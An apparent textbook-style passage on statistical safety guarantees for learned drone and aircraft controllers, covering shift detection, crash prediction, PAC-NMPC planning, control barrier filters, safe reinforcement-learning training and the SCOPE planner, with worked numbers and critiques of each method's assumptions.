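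Suppose the upper limit on the cost is 10%, with δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. After ten flights the margin is 40 percentage points. If each crash costs 1, the drone has to crash six times in those ten flights to trigger an alarm. Smaller shifts take many more flights to detect. For an average cost of 15%, the operator needs 644.

With a graded cost, a detector can identify a shift without any crashes. Farid and colleagues used a cost of 0 for staying at least half a metre from every obstacle, rising to 1 at contact. A flight whose closest approach is 25 centimetres has a cost of 0.5. In simulation, they changed the number of obstacles and the gaps between them, and drew 2,000 sets of ten courses at each level of difficulty. The detector never mistook a harmful shift for a harmless one or the reverse, but it often returned "unknown" when the cost had changed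 little. Two standard detectors, which monitor the network's outputs, detected harmful shifts about as well but also flagged harmless ones.

The guarantee on missed shifts doesn't count an "unknown" verdict as a miss, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would meet it. Ruling out a harmful shift also takes many flights. If the lower limit on the training cost is 8%, the drone needs 252 flights at zero cost before the detector can rule one out with the same δ′. An operator who wants to check after every flight needs a sequential version of the detector.

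### Predicting a failure before it happens

A shift detector needs several completed flights, so it can't prevent a crash on the current one. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to predict during a flight whether the policy will crash. This network works with any existing policy, which it treats as a black box. For the Parrot Swing, it takes the four latest depth images as input, 20 times a second. The drone takes about half a second to stop, so a useful alarm has to come at least ten images before the collision.

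A prediction counts as wrong if the network misses a crash or raises an alarm on a flight that would have succeeded. Since the prediction for each flight in a new environment is either right or wrong, the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the predictor just as it does to a policy. The team used 10,000 simulated courses for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. They tested two kinds of course, one with randomly placed obstacles and one with extra obstacles hidden behind others.

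| Result | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's collision rate in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Bound on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions in 15 real flights | 1 | 2 |
| Real collisions predicted | 2 of 2 | 9 of 9 |

When an alarm stopped a real flight, the team flew the course again without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. All three errors were false alarms. The predictor caught all nine collisions, which is encouraging, but with so few cases, we can rule out only miss rates above 40% at 99% confidence. As in the earlier Swing trials, the depth images came from motion capture, so the flights did not test a real camera.

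The bound on wrong predictions limits missed crashes only loosely. With random obstacles, it allows missed crashes in up to 12.8% of flights. Only 25.3% of flights end in a crash, so the predictor could miss about half of all crashes and still satisfy the bound. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. If a policy crashes in 1% of flights, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 1% of flights.

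Farid and colleagues address this with separate bounds for the two kinds of error. The *missed-alarm rate* is the fraction of crashes that the predictor misses, and the *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of successful flights that it interrupts. Training minimises a bound on a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × missed-alarm rate + λ × false-alarm rate

A small λ (lambda) gives more weight to missed crashes but causes more false alarms. The final bound limits only the missed-alarm rate when λ is 0 and only the false-alarm rate when λ is 1. In simulation, the measured rates on 20,000 held-out courses stayed close to these limits across a range of weights.

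The strength of each limit depends mainly on how many examples of the rarer outcome the team has. In held-out testing, the predictor has to catch all of 90 independent crashes to establish with 99% confidence that its missed-alarm rate is at most 5%. A policy that crashes in 1% of flights needs about 9,000 flights to produce that many crashes. In practice these crashes have to come from a simulator, so the limit on missed alarms may not hold for crashes with causes the simulator does not reproduce, such as a reflection or a weak battery.

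## Adding safety checks during flight

A failure predictor can warn of a crash, but the drone still needs a safe alternative to its planned command. Other in-flight checks supply one by changing the command or the plan.

An average risk over many orchards is of limited use to an operator about to launch in a particular one. If the first depth images show dense branches, the risk of this flight may be far above the average, and a bound computed beforehand can't reflect that. A check during flight can use the latest depth image, the drone's current speed and its planned path. But it has no information about space the camera hasn't seen, and it usually has to finish within a fraction of a second.

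### Sampling the next second of flight

*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, ten times a second, computes a new statistical limit on collisions for a small aeroplane with an 81-centimetre wingspan. The method is a form of *model predictive control*, in which a computer plans a short stretch of flight, executes the start of the plan and then plans again.

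It uses three networks trained in simulation. The *actor* is the learned policy, and the *critic* estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. The *sensor predictor* takes the current depth image, reduced to 16 by 12 pixels, and predicts what the camera would see from a future position. The actor needs these predictions to plan ahead, because its commands depend on images that the camera hasn't taken yet. Each planning cycle works as follows:

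1. The actor chooses a command, a model of the aircraft computes the next state, and the sensor predictor supplies the next image. Repeating this gives a first plan of 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds.
2. If this plan breaks a safety limit, the computer starts from the previous cycle's plan instead.
3. The computer draws 1,024 variations of the plan and simulates each one with random disturbances.
4. It counts a violation whenever a simulated flight comes within 0.6 metres of an observed obstacle point or breaks the limits on speed or height.
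5. An optimiser adjusts the plan to lower its cost, while keeping the upper limit on the violation probability at or below 10%, with 95% confidence.
6. The aircraft flies the first tenth of a second of the plan, and the cycle starts again.

The limit on the violation probability has three parts:

limit = estimated violation probability + αd + ln(1/δ) / (αM)

Here M is the number of simulated flights, and d grows as the optimiser moves the plan away from the one that produced the samples. The optimiser picks the positive number α that makes the total smallest. With M = 1,024, δ = 0.05, no violations and no change of plan, d is 1/2, the best α is 0.076, and the limit is 7.6%. If another 1,024 simulations of the finished plan produced no violations, binomial tail inversion would give a limit of 0.29%, but running them would take extra computing time. With the looser formula, the optimiser can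 evaluate a changed plan using samples it already has.

### What the limit assumes

The collision limit does not depend on the sensor predictor, because the computer checks the simulated flights against depth images measured within the past second. But a poor prediction can still lead to a bad first plan. When Polevoy and colleagues replaced the predictor with a simple geometric projection of the current image, the success rate in simulation fell from 90% to 11%.

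The predictor does affect a second limit, which requires the critic's expected cost at the end of the plan to be lower than its current value. To allow for errors in the networks, the computer randomly switches off some of their units in each simulated flight. The resulting spread only approximates the true uncertainty, and Polevoy and colleagues leave calibrating it to future work.

The collision limit holds only if the model of the aircraft and its disturbances is accurate, the depth readings are correct and the position is known. It also covers only obstacles that the camera has observed. A post hidden behind a pillar causes no violations in the simulated flights, so a plan that runs straight through the post can have a low limit.

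### A limit on each plan is not a limit on the mission

Polevoy and colleagues state that each limit applies only to one plan and does not guarantee the safety of the whole flight. A ten-second flight involves 100 plans, and adding up 100 limits of 10% gives 1,000%, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Limiting the probability of a violation during the whole flight to 1% this way, with 99% confidence, would require a limit of 0.01% on each plan with 99.99% confidence. That takes about 92,000 simulated flights without a violation for each plan.

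A plan can also be safe for 1.1 seconds but end in front of a wall. The aeroplane can't reliably stop and turn around in a dead end, so there may be no safe plan in the next cycle. The critic helps it avoid such traps, but the critic's estimates come with no guarantee about the true remaining cost.

### The fixed-wing flights

In 100 simulated rooms with obstacles arranged as traps, the combined system reached the goal without a violation in 90%, compared with 81% for the actor alone. A version with a map and a conventional route planner, but no learned networks, succeeded in 85%. With an added horizontal bar, a type of obstacle absent from training, the actor's success rate fell to 46%, while the other two systems each succeeded in 76%.

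The real flights used ten randomly generated layouts. The combined system succeeded in eight, and the other two systems in four each. If the combined system's true success rate were the same as another system's, a gap this large in its favour would occur about 8% of the time. Eight successes in ten show, with 99% confidence, only that its failure rate is at most 61%. The flights tested the systems on real images from the aircraft's own depth camera, and in one flight a burst of sensor noise made the collision limit jump. However, motion capture supplied the aircraft's position and speed, and a laptop on the ground did the planning.

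### Correcting commands with a barrier function

A simpler check leaves the policy in charge and alters a command only when it is about to become unsafe. It uses a *control barrier function*, h, which assigns a number to each state of the vehicle. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. In the definition given by Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, every safe state must have at least one available command for which:

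rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The vehicle may therefore approach an obstacle quickly from far away, but it must stop approaching at the edge of the safe set. If a command breaks this condition, a small optimisation called a *quadratic program* finds the nearest command that satisfies it. Marzari and colleagues also analyse their policy offline to find where it tends to output dangerous actions, and use the results to add unsafe areas. They tested this on a wheeled robot and a robotic boat.

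Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind *MAD*, added a barrier filter to a learned quadrotor policy. The policy turns a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels into a thrust and an attitude 100 times a second, and the filter corrects the resulting acceleration. Let r be the vector from the nearest observed obstacle point to the drone. The barrier function is:

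B = |r|² − r_safe²

A command changes the drone's acceleration, not its speed, so the filter needs a condition that includes the second derivative of B:

B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0

For a stationary obstacle, Ḃ = 2r·v and B̈ = 2|v|² + 2r·a, where v is the drone's velocity and a its acceleration. Everything except a is known, so the quadratic program is easy to solve.

Suppose the drone flies straight at a tree trunk at 5 metres per second, with r_safe = 0.5 metres, α₁ = 8 and α₀ = 16. At a distance of 5 metres, it may accelerate towards the trunk by up to 4.6 m/s². At 4 metres it must brake by at least 2.25 m/s², and at 3 metres by at least 8.3 m/s². If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² forwards and 3 m/s² to the left at 4 metres, the filter changes the forward part to braking at 2.25 m/s² and leaves the sideways part unchanged.

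The calculation took 0.09 milliseconds on average and at most 0.39, a small part of the 10 milliseconds between commands. Zhang and colleagues measured the filter's effect in eight simulated scenes that the policy had not trained in, with 50 flights per scene at each speed.

| Target speed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
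| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter helped at every speed, and the average speed changed by less than 4%. But Zhang and colleagues call the filter's output "provably safe", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 47.5%, even if some of the failures were drones that never reached the goal. The published optimisation doesn't limit acceleration, which is probably one reason for the failures. In the tree example, a drone flying at 7 metres per second would need to brake at 12.25 m/s² from 4 metres away, which in level flight means tilting by more than 50 degrees. If the drone can't brake that hard, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover obstacles missing from the depth image. In simulated tests with dense moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 flights, and most failures involved an obstacle approaching from a blind spot.

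The real drone flew ten times at each of three speeds in four indoor layouts. The reported failures were one flight at 5 metres per second and three at 7, all in the two most cluttered layouts. The drone also flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 metres per second. The real flights compared the full system with a conventional planner, so only the simulations show how much the filter contributed.

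### Limiting the risk during training

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar correction to the training updates. Write V for the amount by which a policy exceeds its safety limit, such as a collision probability of 5% per episode. Ordinary training proposes a change to the network's weights, and the method finds the closest change ξ that satisfies:

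αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

Here ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the weights, and α and β are positive constants. A policy can change freely while it is well within its limit, but it has to become safer if it exceeds the limit.

In theory, if the first policy meets the limit and every update uses enough rollouts, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. The margin depends on sampling error and on any bias in the estimates of V and its gradient. This guarantee applies to the policies produced during training, and the method does not check the drone's commands in flight.

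The drone experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. Their network has more than 131,000 weights and went through about 4,000 updates. If each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, keeping the sampling error within 0.1 with 99% confidence over the whole training would require about 680 million rollouts per update. The experiment used 8,192 simulated drones for 24 steps each. The size of the bias is also unknown.

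The training also limited a discounted sum of costs instead of the collision probability, because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for converting one limit into the other. With the drone's discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the formula turns the intended 5% limit into one far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. This happens because discounting gives almost no weight to a collision near the end of an episode.

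The practical results are better than these limits suggest. In simulation, the method had a low rate of safety violations and earned about as much reward as ordinary training with penalties for unsafe behaviour. In hardware tests, a palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotor flew between changing targets, avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues don't report the number of real flights or the success rate, so these tests demonstrate the method but don't measure its risk.

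### Entering only space the drone has seen

The previous methods allow a drone to fly into space its camera has never observed. *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a planner rather than a learned policy, forbids this. It divides the world into small cubes and labels each one free, occupied or unknown. The drone may occupy a position only if every cube in a safety box around it is labelled free. With 10-centimetre cubes, a drone that needs 40 centimetres on each side and 20 above and below requires a box of 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 free cubes.

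The planner plots a route to the goal as if unknown space were free. It finds the first point on this route where the safety box contains an unknown cube, then looks for a place from which the camera could see the unknown part of the box. If the drone can't reach that place through certified space, the planner treats it as a new goal and repeats the procedure. This is especially useful when a drone has to climb through an opening in a floor, because its forward-facing camera can't see the space directly above it.

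In 100 simulated missions across five unknown environments, SCOPE reached every goal and almost never entered uncertified space. Yuan and colleagues also demonstrated it on a real drone in four scenarios. They prove that if the sensor is perfect and free space stays free, an exhaustive version of the search will reach the goal whenever a suitable sequence of observations exists. The proof therefore does not cover wires that the sensor misses or people who walk into space the drone has already checked. Five simulated environments are also too few to support a strong statistical claim about new buildings.

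Looking first takes time, but letting the drone keep moving smoothly while it gathers observations cut the average mission time by 27%. The rule also limits speed, because the drone must be able to stop within the space it has seen. With 4 metres of certified space ahead, braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, its top speed is 5.8 m/s. An aeroplane that can't hover would instead have to keep a safe turning path within certified space.

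| Method | What it guarantees | Period covered | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-NMPC (Polevoy and colleagues) | Violation probability of at most 10%, with 95% confidence | The 1.1 seconds of one plan | Accurate aircraft model, position and depth readings; no collision with unseen obstacles | 1,024 simulated flights per sampling round; a laptop on the ground |
| Barrier filter (Zhang and colleagues) | The drone stays outside a safety radius | As long as the condition holds | The drone can carry out the command; the camera sees the obstacle | Under 0.4 milliseconds per command; little change in average speed |
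| Safe training (Mestres and colleagues) | Policies stay close to a safety limit | Whole episodes, throughout training | Enough rollouts and small bias, neither established in the drone experiment | About 790 million simulated steps; no optimisation in flight |
| SCOPE (Yuan and colleagues) | The drone enters only space it has seen to be free | Every executed movement | Correct map, accurate path tracking, static surroundings | Detours and slower flight to gather views |

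### Recomputing the bound

A bound computed for the policy alone doesn't apply once a check can correct the policy's commands. Each correction changes the camera's next images, which changes the policy's later commands. The drone may avoid a tree but then enter a dead end that it would otherwise have missed.

The two risks are related, because a flight in which the check never intervenes is the same with or without it:

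risk with the check ≤ risk without it + probability that the check intervenes at least once

This is useful only if interventions are rare. Zhang and colleagues' filter was active in 13% of control steps in their complex simulation tests. At that rate, a 13-second flight would contain about 170 corrections, so the second term could be close to 100%.

A held-out test of the combined system is better, with the policy, the filter's settings and any emergency behaviour all frozen. If the team designed the filter before seeing the original test results, it can test the policy with and without the filter in the same environments, using a Bonferroni correction. Otherwise the team needs fresh environments. The test should count failures to reach the goal as well as collisions, since a cautious filter can replace collisions with such failures.

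This test also bounds the probability of failure over a whole flight, which PAC-NMPC does not do. Given the ten failures in 100 simulated rooms, the probability of failure in a new room is at most 19%, with 99% confidence, provided nobody used those rooms for tuning. This bound accounts for any flights in which the planner ran out of safe options.

For PAC-Bayes or Pick-to-Learn, the team has to include the check in every rollout used to compute the bound. Closed-loop verification requires a model of both the check and the policy. A conformal obstacle margin based on the worst viewpoint does not have to account for the check, because it already covers any route through the calibrated positions.
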